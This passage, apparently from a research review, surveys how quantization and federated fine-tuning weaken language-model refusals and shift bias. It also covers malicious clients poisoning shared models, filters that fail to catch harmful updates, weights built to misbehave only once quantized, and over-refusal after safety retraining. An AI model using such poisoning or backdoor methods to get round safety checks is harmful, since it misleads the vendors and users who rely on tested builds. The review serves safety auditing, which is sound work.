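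A companion paper, Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3*, found that most models still refused adequately in GGUF formats down to Q3_K_S, but that Q2_K was catastrophic for small models. It recommends replicating the results on other hardware and datasets before using them to make deployment decisions.

### Why a quality score cannot replace a safety test

A vendor cannot use a quality score in place of a safety test, because refusals can fall sharply while quality holds. Kadadekar found ten builds in which this happened. A stricter quality threshold would not solve the problem, since the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B had no change in BERTScore and its refusal rate still fell by 20.9 points.

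The vendor also could not work out how quality and safety are related in one model and apply that to the next. Kadadekar tested 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure to see whether the two moved together as precision fell. In every pairing, the answer differed between models. For example, BERTScore and refusals moved in the same direction in three models and in opposite directions in the other three. Each correlation rests on only a few builds, so the individual figures are weak, and the ten builds are stronger evidence.

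Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), found the same problem in a different kind of quantization. As a chatbot writes, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a memory called the KV cache. Many servers save space by rounding the numbers in this cache without changing the model's weights. In Mistral-7B, rounding the cache raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 3 percent, but the model lost 15.2 percent of its refusals. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B largely stopped refusing, while Llama-3.1-8B still refused. The researchers tested eleven models and found no bit-width that was safe for all of them.

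These results make sense because quality tests mostly measure performance on ordinary text, where a model may do well even if its refusals have weakened. AWQ and GPTQ are usually calibrated on ordinary text too, so calibration can also fail to account for refusals.

### Screening builds by how they refuse

Kadadekar noticed that damaged builds also worded their refusals differently. A healthy model tends to open many of its refusals the same way, with something like "I can't help with that." The damaged builds varied their openings more and wrote longer refusals.

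The Refusal Template Stability Index uses this to screen builds by measuring four features of their refusals: the share with the most common opening, the share of openings that occur only once, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average length. The software compares each feature with the original model's, scales the size of each change to between 0 and 1, and adds up the four results, giving more weight to features that tracked refusal losses more closely. A build that scores 0.10 or higher goes on to direct safety testing.

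The screen flagged 22 of the 45 quantized builds, including all ten dangerous ones. A vendor who relied on it would have needed to test only about half the builds.

The evidence does not yet justify trusting the screen that far. Kadadekar set the weights and the cutoff on the same 45 builds. Refitting the weights with one build left out at a time gave the same result, but the four features and the cutoff stayed fixed. Only ten of the builds were dangerous, so the true detection rate could be as low as 72 percent even though the screen caught all ten. Kadadekar says that users would have to recalibrate the screen for other models and software, and that a low score does not certify a build as safe.

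The screen also saves less work than it seems to, because the vendor still has to send harmful requests to both builds to collect refusals, which is most of the work of a refusal test. Counting the refusals in those replies would measure the loss directly. All ten builds lost at least 10 points by definition, so counting refusals should identify all of them. Kadadekar reports that the change in refusal rate identified only eight, a puzzling result that may again reflect two different refusal scores. The wording of refusals could be a useful extra warning sign, but it is a weak reason to skip the refusal test.

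Internal measurements of the models worked even less well. Kadadekar tried four, and none reliably distinguished the dangerous builds from the others.

### When the calibration text is harmful

Chen and colleagues report some of the largest changes. Three of their four quantization methods train the model on a small set of examples, and the team tried three sets of just ten examples each. The first contained ordinary conversations, the second harmful requests with harmful answers, and the third harmless instructions with answers that subtly encouraged the model to comply with anything.

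The original Llama-2-7B answered 0.3 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench. After 4-bit quantization using the dataset of ordinary conversations, it answered between 17 and 42 percent, depending on the quantization method. With either of the other datasets, it answered between 71 and 85 percent. Gemma-7B's rate rose from 9.2 percent to between 21 and 39 percent with ordinary conversations, and to between 53 and 70 percent with the other datasets. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general helpfulness, was 6.65 before quantization and between 6.4 and 6.7 in all of these 4-bit versions.

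Rounding probably causes little of this damage, because the 8-bit builds were nearly as bad as the 4-bit ones. With ordinary conversations, one method gave 18.5 percent at 4 bits and 17.1 percent at 8 bits, although 8-bit rounding errors are about 17 times smaller. The training that accompanies these methods is a more likely cause. The results are therefore much more useful as evidence of the risk from the examples used during quantization than as evidence about simple rounding.

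The remaining method, AWQ, involves no such training. Chen and colleagues tested it at a high temperature, at which the original Llama model already answered 29.8 percent of harmful requests. The 4-bit build answered 42.4 percent, 12.6 points more. Comparing 42.4 percent with the 0.3 percent measured under normal settings would greatly exaggerate the effect. The 8-bit build answered 39.1 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the other audits, where 8-bit builds changed little.

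### Different tests, different answers

Agnihotri and colleagues ran a wide range of tests on Qwen3-4B, with about 300 questions in each. The results for the simplest 4-bit format, which they call INT4, varied a great deal:

| Test | Original | 4-bit (INT4) | 4-bit (AWQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with requests to deceive | 42.7% | 53.7% | 45.3% |
| Complied with unsafe requests (SORRY-Bench) | 14.7% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
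| Truthfulness, multiple choice | 51.5% | 51.9% | 50.3% |
| Avoided bias, multiple choice | 42.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Followed clear instructions | 83.3% | 82.3% | 77.7% |

A vendor who tested only truthfulness would have concluded that nothing had changed and missed that, on unsafe requests, INT4 did worse than the original and AWQ did better.

With 300 questions, some of these differences could be due to chance. If the two sets of replies are treated as independent samples, the 4.3-point rise on SORRY-Bench has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true change could easily be zero. The 11-point rise in deception has a margin of about 8 points, so it is more convincing. Comparing the builds prompt by prompt could narrow these margins.

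The result for the team's smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, could also be misread, for a different reason. At INT4, its compliance with unsafe requests appeared to rise from 56.7 to 77.6 percent, but the share of replies stuck in repetitive loops also rose, from 3 to 42 percent. When asked for an insult, the model rambled about not "insinuating" anyone. A build that loops this often is useless, and some of its apparent compliance may be nonsense that the AI judge mistook for an answer.

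### Bias that averages and short tests miss

As with refusals, individual answers to general knowledge questions can change after quantization while the average barely moves. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that 4-bit GPTQ lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy by only 0.6 points but flipped 8.3 percent of its answers between right and wrong. That works out to about 4.4 percent going from right to wrong and 3.8 percent from wrong to right.

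Hua and colleagues found the same pattern in social bias. They compared 5.1 million responses from ten models and 50 quantized versions. In one set of multi-turn conversations, 21 percent of responses flipped between biased and unbiased where the average score had not changed significantly. Answers the model had been uncertain about flipped 10 to 20 percent of the time, while confident answers rarely changed, as one would expect if rounding mainly affects choices between almost equally likely answers.

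About 2 percent of average bias scores changed significantly after quantization to 8 bits, compared with 9 to 13 percent at 4 bits. These changes were as likely to reduce bias as to increase it.

Such flips matter most if they affect some groups more than others. Across the quantized builds of Qwen2.5-14B, biased responses fell by 10.3 points in questions about short people and rose by 7.0 points in questions about men, a difference that an overall score would mostly hide. However, the program that labelled the open-ended answers tended to overcount changes in some datasets, so Hua and colleagues treat the flip rates there as upper limits.

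Counting flips in only one direction can also make them look worse than they are. According to Ferrara's summary, *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that 3-bit rounding made 6 to 21 percent of previously unbiased answers stereotypical. Unbiased answers can only stay the same or get worse, so judging the overall effect also requires the number of biased answers that improved.

A drop in biased responses does not necessarily mean that the model has become fairer. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) reports that one 8-bit format cut biased responses in SmolLM2-1.7B by 15.1 points while barely changing accuracy. The paper warns that such drops can come from changes in how often a model declines to answer. The direction of the change also varied with model size. One 4-bit format increased biased responses by 3.2 points in a Qwen model with 1.7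 billion weights but reduced them by 1.8 points in one with eight billion.

#### Open-ended answers

Ferrara gave models the opening of an article that expressed a stereotype and asked them to continue it, which calls for a longer answer than a multiple-choice question or a direct harmful request. Ferrara counted an answer as a "rebuttal" if it challenged or corrected the stereotype or declined to go on. At full precision, 86 percent of Qwen3.6-27B's answers and 63 percent of Gemma-4-31B's were rebuttals.

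At 4.0 bits per weight and above, the share of answers that rebutted the stereotype changed by between −1.1 and +4.4 points. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points in every build. The two most compressed Qwen builds just repeated the opening they had been given, instead of rebutting the stereotype, in 26 and 53 percent of answers. Gemma at 2.2 bits and a separate model trained to work at 1 bit continued past the opening and endorsed the stereotype 17 and 20 points more often than before.

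Ordinary safety checks detected little of this. The 1-bit model still refused 98.8 percent of harmful requests, although its score on a multiple-choice bias test fell by 7.7 points. The 2.8-bit Qwen build passed all the short checks, even though a quarter of its article continuations added nothing to the prompt.

In a magazine article about this research, Ferrara reported that quantized models produced unprompted stereotypes in roughly 24 to 27 percent of open-ended answers, in all eight languages tested. That range covers all the levels of compression, so it mainly shows how common the stereotypes were, not whether quantization caused them. *QuantiBias* compares each quantized model with its original. Those comparisons are better evidence of what quantization does, and they show problems only at very low precision.

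Even so, Ferrara does not claim that 4-bit builds are equivalent to the originals, and no build in the study had between 2.8 and 4.0 bits per weight. For Gemma at 2.2 bits, the loss in rebuttals was also 27.6 points by one AI judge's scores but only 9.8 by the other's.

The files labeled "3-bit" in this study store 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight, because the format keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. These labels overstate how far the model has been compressed, contrary to the magazine article, which said that labels understate it. A buyer who reads that 3-bit builds are safe, or unsafe, needs to know how many bits per weight the tested file used.

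#### Other languages

Most of these tests are in English, which may make quantization look safer than it is for people who use other languages. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) averaged the changes from five quantization methods and found that responses to harmful instructions changed less in English than in the other languages tested, as did answers on a question-answering test of bias. But in a simpler test of stereotyped sentences, English scores changed more than French ones. English results are therefore a poor guide to other languages, since they can understate or overstate the change.

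### "Usually neutral" or "test every build"?

There is a good case that quantization is usually neutral for safety. Seven of Prasad and Pal's nine models were no easier to attack at 4 bits. In Kadadekar's GGUF series, the judge's refusal measure changed by no more than 3 points for any build at Q4_K_M or higher precision, and Ferrara's larger models continued to give rebuttals at precisions as low as 4 bits. Hua and colleagues found that significant changes in bias were split about equally between increases and decreases. The most alarming figures come mainly from very small models, very low precision, builds that may have been broken, or methods that also train the model. A vendor who quantizes a strong model to 8 bits in a standard format will probably see little change, and could reasonably worry more about the temperature setting.

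But a customer receives one particular build, and the average across many builds may not describe it. Two of Prasad and Pal's nine models got worse. Even if the nine were a random sample of all chat models, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 3 to 60 percent. There is also no reliable way to identify the bad builds in advance. Quality scores, the name of the method and the number of bits have each been misleading in at least one of these audits. Research cited by Kadadekar has also shown that someone can deliberately prepare a model's weights so that it misbehaves only once quantized.

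These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an untested build can be risky even if most builds change little. Whether to test a build depends on how much time and effort the test takes, and automated tests take little. Xu and colleagues offer an audit for quantized models that takes 35 minutes. With a test that short available, it is hard to justify skipping a basic safety check on any build that will reach the public, even if the chance of a serious problem is small. The evidence here does not show that repeating a three-week red-team exercise for every file format would be worthwhile.

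Several differences between the audits help explain why they disagree.

**Model size.** Kadadekar found the largest losses in small models, and the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model broke down at a precision that the 4-billion-weight version tolerated. But Hua and colleagues found no steady improvement with size between 0.5 and 14 billion weights.

Two builds of the same model can give different safety results even when both use the same quantization method. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B fell by 22.7 points, whereas Kaya's AWQ build of the same model showed no significant change on jailbreak prompts. The two tests used different prompts, and the builds may have been made with different settings.

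**Starting safety.** Before quantization, SmolLM3-3B had the weakest refusals of the models Prasad and Pal tested, and it deteriorated most. A model with weak refusals probably has more close calls between refusing and complying, which rounding can flip. But a less safe model doesn't always lose more safety. In Kharinaev's tests, Mistral-7B started out less safe than Llama-3.1-8B, yet AWQ reduced its safety less.

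The measured drop in safety depends on the test questions. Kharinaev and colleagues made a harder version of an existing question set, XSafety, by keeping the questions that GPT-4o rated as likely to be refused and then removing poor ones by hand. Quantizing Llama with AWQ lowered its share of safe answers by 0.6 percentage points on XSafety and by 3.6 points on the filtered set. Multiple-choice tests can miss even drastic changes. The team also tested a version of Llama that someone had deliberately modified to remove its refusals. Human raters found 37 percent of its answers unsafe, compared with 7 percent for the original, yet both versions scored 73.9 on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

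Figures from audits that used different judges cannot safely be compared. Agnihotri and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B's compliance with SORRY-Bench requests twice, using different AI judges and somewhat different set-ups. The unquantized model's compliance rate was 14.7 percent in the first measurement and 35.9 percent in the second, and quantizing to 4 bits raised it by 4.3 and 8.2 points respectively. In Kadadekar's test of a Mistral build, keyword matching and an AI judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart.

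### The largest models

Very little of this evidence applies directly to the most capable commercial models. None of these audits quantized the weights of a model with more than about 31 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but quantized only the cache. Kadadekar warns against extending the results to models with 13 or 70 billion parameters, let alone to frontier systems, without a matching test.

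Ferrara's two larger models were stable at 4 bits, which is mildly encouraging. But two models are too few to support a much broader conclusion, especially since the cache study found that the point of collapse differed so much between model families. To settle the question, an outsider would need access to both the original and the quantized build of a frontier model, and companies that keep their weights private rarely give customers access to both.

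### Repairing a quantized model

If a quantized build fails its safety test, the vendor can use more bits or another quantization method. Researchers have also proposed ways to preserve or restore refusals while keeping the smaller file.

Chen and colleagues repair the safety of quantized models with a method called Q-resafe. It uses the original model to help create a set of safety examples, then trains the quantized model on them with direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to give preferred answers and less likely to give rejected ones. To protect the model's other abilities, Q-resafe changes only the weights that matter most for safety. Chen and colleagues report that this restored the quantized models' safety to about the level of the originals, with little loss of usefulness.

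It may be better to prevent the damage. In *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary quantization is risky because it is designed only to keep the model good at predicting text. Their method is designed to preserve safety as well. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* proposes protecting the weights most important for fairness and safety.

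Either approach produces a new build with its own errors, so the vendor still has to test the result. Repairing a model by training it to refuse the requests in one dataset might also leave it vulnerable to other requests, or make it refuse too much.

*MOMAT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts a filter in front of the quantized model without changing its weights. A small separate model compares each prompt with stored examples of harmful and harmless requests. If the prompt looks harmful, the system returns a safe reply instead of passing the prompt to the quantized model. This could stop many jailbreaks on a phone or tablet, but it would do little about stereotypes in the model's answers to innocent questions.

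## What do further federated rounds do to a tested model?

Federated rounds are further training, so they can change a tested model much more than quantization can. How much they weaken its refusals depends largely on the clients' data, which the vendor usually cannot inspect. Harmful data weaken refusals the most, but ordinary data can also make a model more willing to answer harmful requests.

### How the server combines updates

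The update that a client sends to the server in each round is the difference between the weights it finished with and the weights it received. Most systems combine the updates by federated averaging. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024), in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, give a formula that amounts to:

new weights = old weights + Σ (*m*ₖ / *M*) × Δₖ

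Here Δₖ is the update from client *k*, *m*ₖ is the number of training examples that client has, and *M* is the total for all the clients in the round. A client with twice as much data therefore has twice as much influence.

Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data, and consider a single weight. In every round, two clients raise it by 1 and the other eight leave it unchanged. The average update is 2 / 10 = 0.2, so the shared weight rises by 0.2 a round, which adds up to 1 after five rounds and 8 after forty. In practice, the two clients' updates tend to shrink as the model learns their data, and the other clients may start to lower the weight.

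Many systems use only a few clients in each round. If the server picks three of the ten at random, the weight moves by 0, 0.33 or 0.67, depending on how many of the two it picks. The average move is still 0.2 a round, but the model after any given round depends partly on which clients the server happened to pick.

Federated training doesn't limit how far a weight can move, unlike the earlier rounding example, where the limit was 0.05. Training also moves many weights together in whatever direction makes the clients' text more likely, while rounding errors tend to cancel out. Training only an adapter restricts the change somewhat. Li and colleagues' LoRA adapter for Llama-2-7B had 40 million trainable weights, or 0.59 percent of the total, but a small adapter can still change how the whole model behaves.

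A LoRA adapter stores each change to the model's weights as the product of two small matrices. Servers often average the two matrices separately, which doesn't generally give the average of the clients' changes. For example, if one client's matrices are just the numbers 1 and 1, and another's are 3 and 3, their changes are 1 and 9, which average 5. But the averaged matrices are 2 and 2, which give a change of 4. So even if every client tested its own model, the results would not show how the shared model behaves.

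### When all the data are harmless

Most evidence on training with harmless data comes from centralised fine-tuning, in which one party holds all the data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. They compared training all of a model's weights with training only a LoRA adapter, and measured attack success on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests.

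| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adapter | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

The adapter rows matter more here, because federated systems for language models mostly train adapters. Their results are reassuring for small amounts of data, but at 5,000 examples they remain so for Qwen and not for Llama. If each of the twenty hospitals in the earlier example had 500 records, the adapter would train on 10,000 examples, and the vendor could not know beforehand which of the two its model would behave like.

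A quality check would probably not have revealed the problem. After training on 5,000 examples, the Llama model with the adapter scored 3.3 points lower than the original on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 2.5 points higher on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

Federated training also happens in repeated rounds, unlike a single fine-tuning run. In the closest centralised comparison, *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained models on three harmless tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples and its own adapter, which they merged into the model before starting the next task.

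Training in each of the six task orders left both main models less safe. Average attack success on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, rose from 5.8 to 33.5 percent in Llama-3-8B and from 52.1 to 68.7 percent in Mistral-7B. Training on three successive batches of code, with no change of task, also raised attack success, by 22.9 points in Llama and 17.5 in Mistral.

Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6 to 52.1 percent depending on the order of the tasks. The damage also did not always build up steadily. In one order, Mistral's rate rose to 72.9 percent after two tasks and then fell to 57.9 percent during the third. A vendor that tests its model after ten rounds therefore cannot simply extrapolate the results to forty.

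The models also refused fewer harmless requests. Llama originally refused 72.4 percent of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but after the three tasks it refused 12.3 percent on average. This could be an improvement for a hospital, which is one more reason to measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, offer an explanation based on the models' internal activity. After harmless fine-tuning, a model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but it had become more inclined to comply with any request. Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by copying the original model's final-layer activity at the start of a reply into the fine-tuned model, which restored 97 percent of the original preference for refusing. A general shift towards answering is not very surprising, because the training examples show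 the model answering requests and never refusing them.

Some harmless examples weaken safety more than others. Zhang and colleagues found that open-ended questions were more likely to do so, and that the damaging examples tended to have longer answers. But choosing examples carefully may not be enough to preserve safety. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, and attacks on Llama still succeeded 53 and 67 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for random examples.

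The loss of safety also varies between training runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two models on two harmless datasets, repeating each combination with five random seeds. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every combination. In the most extreme case, the same model trained on the same data for the same time complied with 73 percent of these requests under one seed and 82 percent under another. When they trained one model on its own answers to the same questions, compliance rose much less. This suggests that new content or style causes most of the increase, and new content and style are what the hospitals want the assistant to learn.

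#### Federated runs with only harmless clients

Direct evidence from federated training is scarce. The ideal experiment would take a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, train it for many federated rounds with only harmless clients, and compare its safety before and after. Li and colleagues included runs without malicious clients but focused on the attacks, which caused the large losses in safety.

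One of their other runs comes close. Twelve honest clients trained Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft chat model, on medical exam questions, while three malicious clients trained on harmful data. The server used a filter that seems to have removed the malicious updates. After 20 rounds, attack success on AdvBench had gone from 1.3 to 1.0 percent, and accuracy on the medical questions had risen by 6.7 points. So federated training on harmless medical data can apparently leave refusals intact, at least against AdvBench's blunt requests. But exam questions with fixed answers are very different from the open-ended text that Zhang and colleagues found most damaging.

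Other harmless runs began with models that had not yet learned to refuse. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), ten clients trained the base Llama-2-7B model, rather than the chat version, for 30 rounds. It scored 38.5 out of 100 for safety when the clients had no safety examples, and 95 when 3 percent of their data was safety examples. Its helpfulness scores were almost identical, at 4.24 and 4.23. This run shows how much a few safety examples can add, but it is weak evidence of how much safety an already safe model would lose.

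### Harmful data that nobody noticed

Clients may also hold harmful text without realising it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this "unintended data poisoning" in *FedDetox* and give everyday examples, such as a developer debugging vulnerable code.

Zhu and colleagues simulated ten clients training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model. The clients together had about 16,000 examples, of which 40 percent were harmful. Two clients took part in each of 100 rounds.

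| Test | Starting model | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, blunt requests (AdvBench) | 10.8% | 30.8% |
| Attack success, automated jailbreaks (TAP) | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Attack success, fixed set of jailbreaks (DAN) | 83.6% | 78.5% |
| Complied with unsafe requests (XSTest) | 24.0% | 44.0% |
| Refused safe requests (XSTest) | 7.2% | 2.8% |

The results for blunt requests and XSTest clearly show weaker refusals. The result for automated jailbreaks is less certain, because the test used only 100 questions. The 10-point rise has a margin of error of about 12 points if the two sets of replies are treated as independent samples.

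On the fixed set of 1,405 jailbreak prompts, by contrast, the share that succeeded fell 5 points from 84 percent. With that many prompts, the fall is unlikely to be chance. The high starting rate left little room for the model to get worse, but it does not explain why the model improved. A vendor that reran only this set would have reported that the model had become safer.

These figures may not apply to a real deployment, because the researchers chose the 40 percent share themselves and most hospitals' records probably contain far less text of this kind. The experiment shows that clients can do serious damage without meaning to, but not how often they do.

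As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues put a small classifier on each client's device to flag harmful prompts before training. Attack success on AdvBench ended at 14.0 percent when the classifier replaced the harmful answers with refusals, but still rose from 10.8 to 25.6 percent when it only discarded the flagged examples. The classifier may have missed many harmful examples, or the remaining harmless data may also have weakened the model's refusals. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

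### Malicious clients

A malicious client joins the training to make the shared model answer harmful requests. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated ten clients with 500 examples each and varied the number of malicious clients. The server picked three clients at random in each of 100 rounds. An AI judge then rated the final models' replies to AdvBench requests.

| Malicious clients | Safe answers, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe answers, Qwen2.5-7B |
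|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 96.2% |
| 2 of 10 | 20.8% | 66.9% |
| 3 of 10 | 14.8% | 44.2% |
| 5 of 10 | 7.7% | 24.4% |

Two malicious clients were enough to remove most of Llama's safe answers. Qwen lost fewer, although its share of safe answers fell to 32.3 percent in a run with different data and the same number of malicious clients. The losses did not show in helpfulness scores, which hardly changed for Qwen and rose slightly for Llama.

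The measured loss also depends on how answers are judged. With a simple check for refusal phrases, Llama's share of safe answers fell from 90.8 percent without malicious clients to 60.8 percent with two, a drop of 30 points instead of 55.

Adding honest clients helps only if it lowers the malicious share, because federated averaging depends on the proportion of malicious clients, not their number. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 clients in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*. When 30 of them were malicious, 9.4 percent of the final model's answers were safe, compared with 54.6 percent when all clients were harmless.

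#### Two baselines

Tao and colleagues compared their attacked models with a benign run, meaning the same training without malicious clients, while Zhu and colleagues compared theirs with the starting model. Because the baselines differ, the losses they measured are not directly comparable.

Suppose a chat model gives 95 percent safe answers before training, 80 percent after benign federated rounds, and 30 percent after rounds that include malicious clients. The malicious clients account for 50 points of the loss, but the total loss from the starting model is 65 points. A hospital with a test report on the original model needs to know the total loss, whatever caused it.

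Li and colleagues compare the trained model with the starting model. In the medical training described above, but with ordinary averaging instead of a filter, attack success on AdvBench rose from 1.3 to 83.5 percent in 20 rounds. Accuracy on the medical questions rose by 7.6 points over the same period, so a vendor that checked only the medical answers would have seen an improvement and missed the rise in attack success.

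### How the damage develops over the rounds

Li and colleagues also tracked attack success over 14 rounds in three chat models available in 2024, whose base weights were stored at 4 bits. Nine ordinary clients trained on medical questions, and three malicious clients joined them at the start.

Within five rounds, attack success rose to as much as 57 percent on AdvBench and 65 percent on a second benchmark, JailbreakBench. It hardly changed after the malicious clients left and the ordinary clients continued training alone, because the medical questions did not specifically train the model to refuse again. In the averaging example, the weight would likewise stay where it was if the two clients left after five rounds and the other eight kept sending updates of zero.

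In the last few rounds, only clients with safety examples took part, and attack success fell below 10 percent. But the models also became worse at other tasks. Llama-3.2-3B lost up to 3 percent of its accuracy on medical questions and 20 percent on mathematics.

A client that took part in five early rounds and then left may still affect the model's answers months later, so a list of the clients in the latest round is poor evidence of the model's safety. Testing the model only at the start and the end would reveal the damage, but not when it happened.

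### Can the server recognise a bad update?

Ye and colleagues tested six filters that compare the clients' updates and remove suspicious ones or give them less weight. None helped much. In one set of runs, 26.0 percent of the final model's answers were safe without a filter and 27.9 percent with the best one. The Krum filter gave no weight to two honest clients.

They say the failure happens because updates from honest and malicious clients look alike. Honest clients teach the model to answer ordinary questions in detail, and malicious clients teach it to do the same for harmful questions, so both push it towards answering directly. When Ye and colleagues compared the updates of ten clients with different kinds of data, the harmful ones did not form a separate group.

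Tao and colleagues disagree that the updates are indistinguishable. They trained a simple classifier on updates they had labelled harmless or malicious, using only the changes in the model's first layer. The most accurate version runs a separate copy of the adapter on each client only for detection. In tests on Llama, this version caught at least 99.3 percent of malicious updates and wrongly flagged at most 0.6 percent of harmless ones. With three malicious clients out of ten, it raised the share of safe answers from 14.8 to 77.1 percent, about the same as in the benign run.

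These findings are compatible. Tao and colleagues also tried seven older filters on Llama, which left the model almost as unsafe as before. The older methods mostly look for updates that stand out from the rest, whereas the new classifier is trained beforehand to detect harmful ones. Harmful updates seem to differ from harmless ones, but too subtly to find without labelled examples.

The classifier may work less well in practice than in these tests. Its training examples came from the same sources as the harmful data it later had to detect, so it is uncertain how well it would detect other kinds of harm. The tests also don't show whether it would recognise a client whose data are mostly harmless, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. It needs every client to start its adapter from the same random values, and Tao and colleagues expect it to transfer poorly between models. The most accurate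 version raised the memory needed for training from about 21 to 41 gigabytes.

Filters can also fail because honest clients differ from one another. Li and colleagues found that a filter called DnC kept attack success at 1.0 percent when all the honest clients trained on medical questions, but attack success reached 82.5 percent when half of them trained on mathematics instead. With another filter, ClippedClustering, attack success rose from 0 to 81 percent. Filters might fail in a similar way for a group of hospitals that includes a children's hospital and an eye clinic.

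### Why the cause often stays hidden

A vendor that finds a drop in refusals after ordinary fine-tuning can search the training data for the cause. After federated training, it can examine only the clients' updates, and sometimes it can't see even those.

An update can reveal information about the records used to compute it. Some systems therefore use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts.

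Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 1, 0 and 0 for some weight. A and B agree on the number 7, A and C on 4, and B and C on 2. The first hospital in each pair adds the number and the other subtracts it:

- A sends 1 + 7 + 4 = 12
- B sends 0 − 7 + 2 = −5
- C sends 0 − 4 − 2 = −6

The server adds these up and gets the correct total, 1, but it cannot detect that the whole change came from hospital A. Real systems use much larger random numbers and can handle a client dropping out.

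This protects patients, but it also stops the server from checking each update with a classifier like Tao and colleagues'. Zhu and colleagues' filter could still work because it runs on the client's own device, but a malicious client could switch it off. A vendor that wants to guard against both careless and malicious clients may therefore have to give up some privacy.

Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, argue that these privacy constraints create a distinct kind of failure, in which a model's safety degrades while its ordinary performance looks fine. Each round starts from the previous round's model, so small losses can add up. A drop of half a percentage point in the refusal rate would probably go unnoticed in any one round, but forty such drops would total 20 points. The paper includes no experiments, so it does not show how common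 such failures are.

The argument is weaker for a single shared model. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, but the vendor still has the combined model and can test it with harmful requests after any round, although frequent testing will produce some false alarms. If the model fails, the vendor could go back to an earlier checkpoint, even without knowing which client caused the problem. The vendor would still miss failures that appear only with the kinds of prompts that one hospital's staff write.

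### When every client has its own adapter

Some federated systems produce a different model for each client. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) describes one in which the server updates a shared base model by federated averaging, and each client also trains a small private adapter that stays with that client. The aim is to suit each client's preferences, so a hospital that wants brief notes would not have to compromise with one that wants long ones.

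With twenty hospitals, this produces twenty builds. The vendor can test the shared base, but nurses use it only in combination with their hospital's adapter, which the vendor does not have and which may weaken the base's refusals. A new version of the base can also change how an existing adapter behaves, so a hospital's earlier test may no longer apply even if its adapter has stayed the same.

Jiang and Sarkar measured how well the models trained and matched each client's preferences, so their results don't show whether the models stayed safe. Oh and Bui point out that the server cannot calculate a client's safety score without seeing the outputs of that client's model. The hospitals would have to run the tests themselves or let the vendor run them on site.

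Reporting only the average result would not be enough, because it can hide a poor result at one hospital. If nineteen hospitals' models refuse 99 percent of harmful requests and the twentieth refuses 60 percent, the average is still 97 percent.

### Safety training after the last round

A vendor can try to repair a shared model by training it on safety examples after the federated rounds end. This does not require finding the cause of the damage, so the vendor can do it even if the server never sees the clients' data or individual updates.

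Ye and colleagues trained an attacked model for 500 more steps on 1,000 examples, a mixture of refusals and ordinary helpful answers written by another AI model. By an AI judge's ratings, safe answers rose from 26.0 to 84.2 percent, above the benign run's 66.2 percent, and helpfulness hardly changed. But on a simpler check for refusal phrases, the repaired model scored 77.3 percent, below the benign run's 82.9 percent.

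The source of the examples also affected safety. The judge rated only 44.2 percent of the repaired model's answers safe when the examples came from an existing dataset, compared with 72.9 percent when the damaged model wrote its own. However, the model's helpfulness score fell from 4.14 to 3.73 when it used its own examples.

Even fewer examples may be enough after harmless fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues brought attack success back to zero with 10 safety examples after training on 100 harmless ones, and with 50 after training on 5,000. In one Llama model, making replies begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 85.7 to 34.9 percent without changing any weights. This fits the evidence that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests.

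Safety training can also cause over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety examples into each of their three tasks instead of waiting until the end. This lowered Mistral's average attack success to 1.0 percent, but the share of harmless prompts it refused because they sounded dangerous rose from 13.0 to 66.4 percent. The model's scores on the three tasks barely fell, so a vendor that checked only those scores would have missed the extra refusals.

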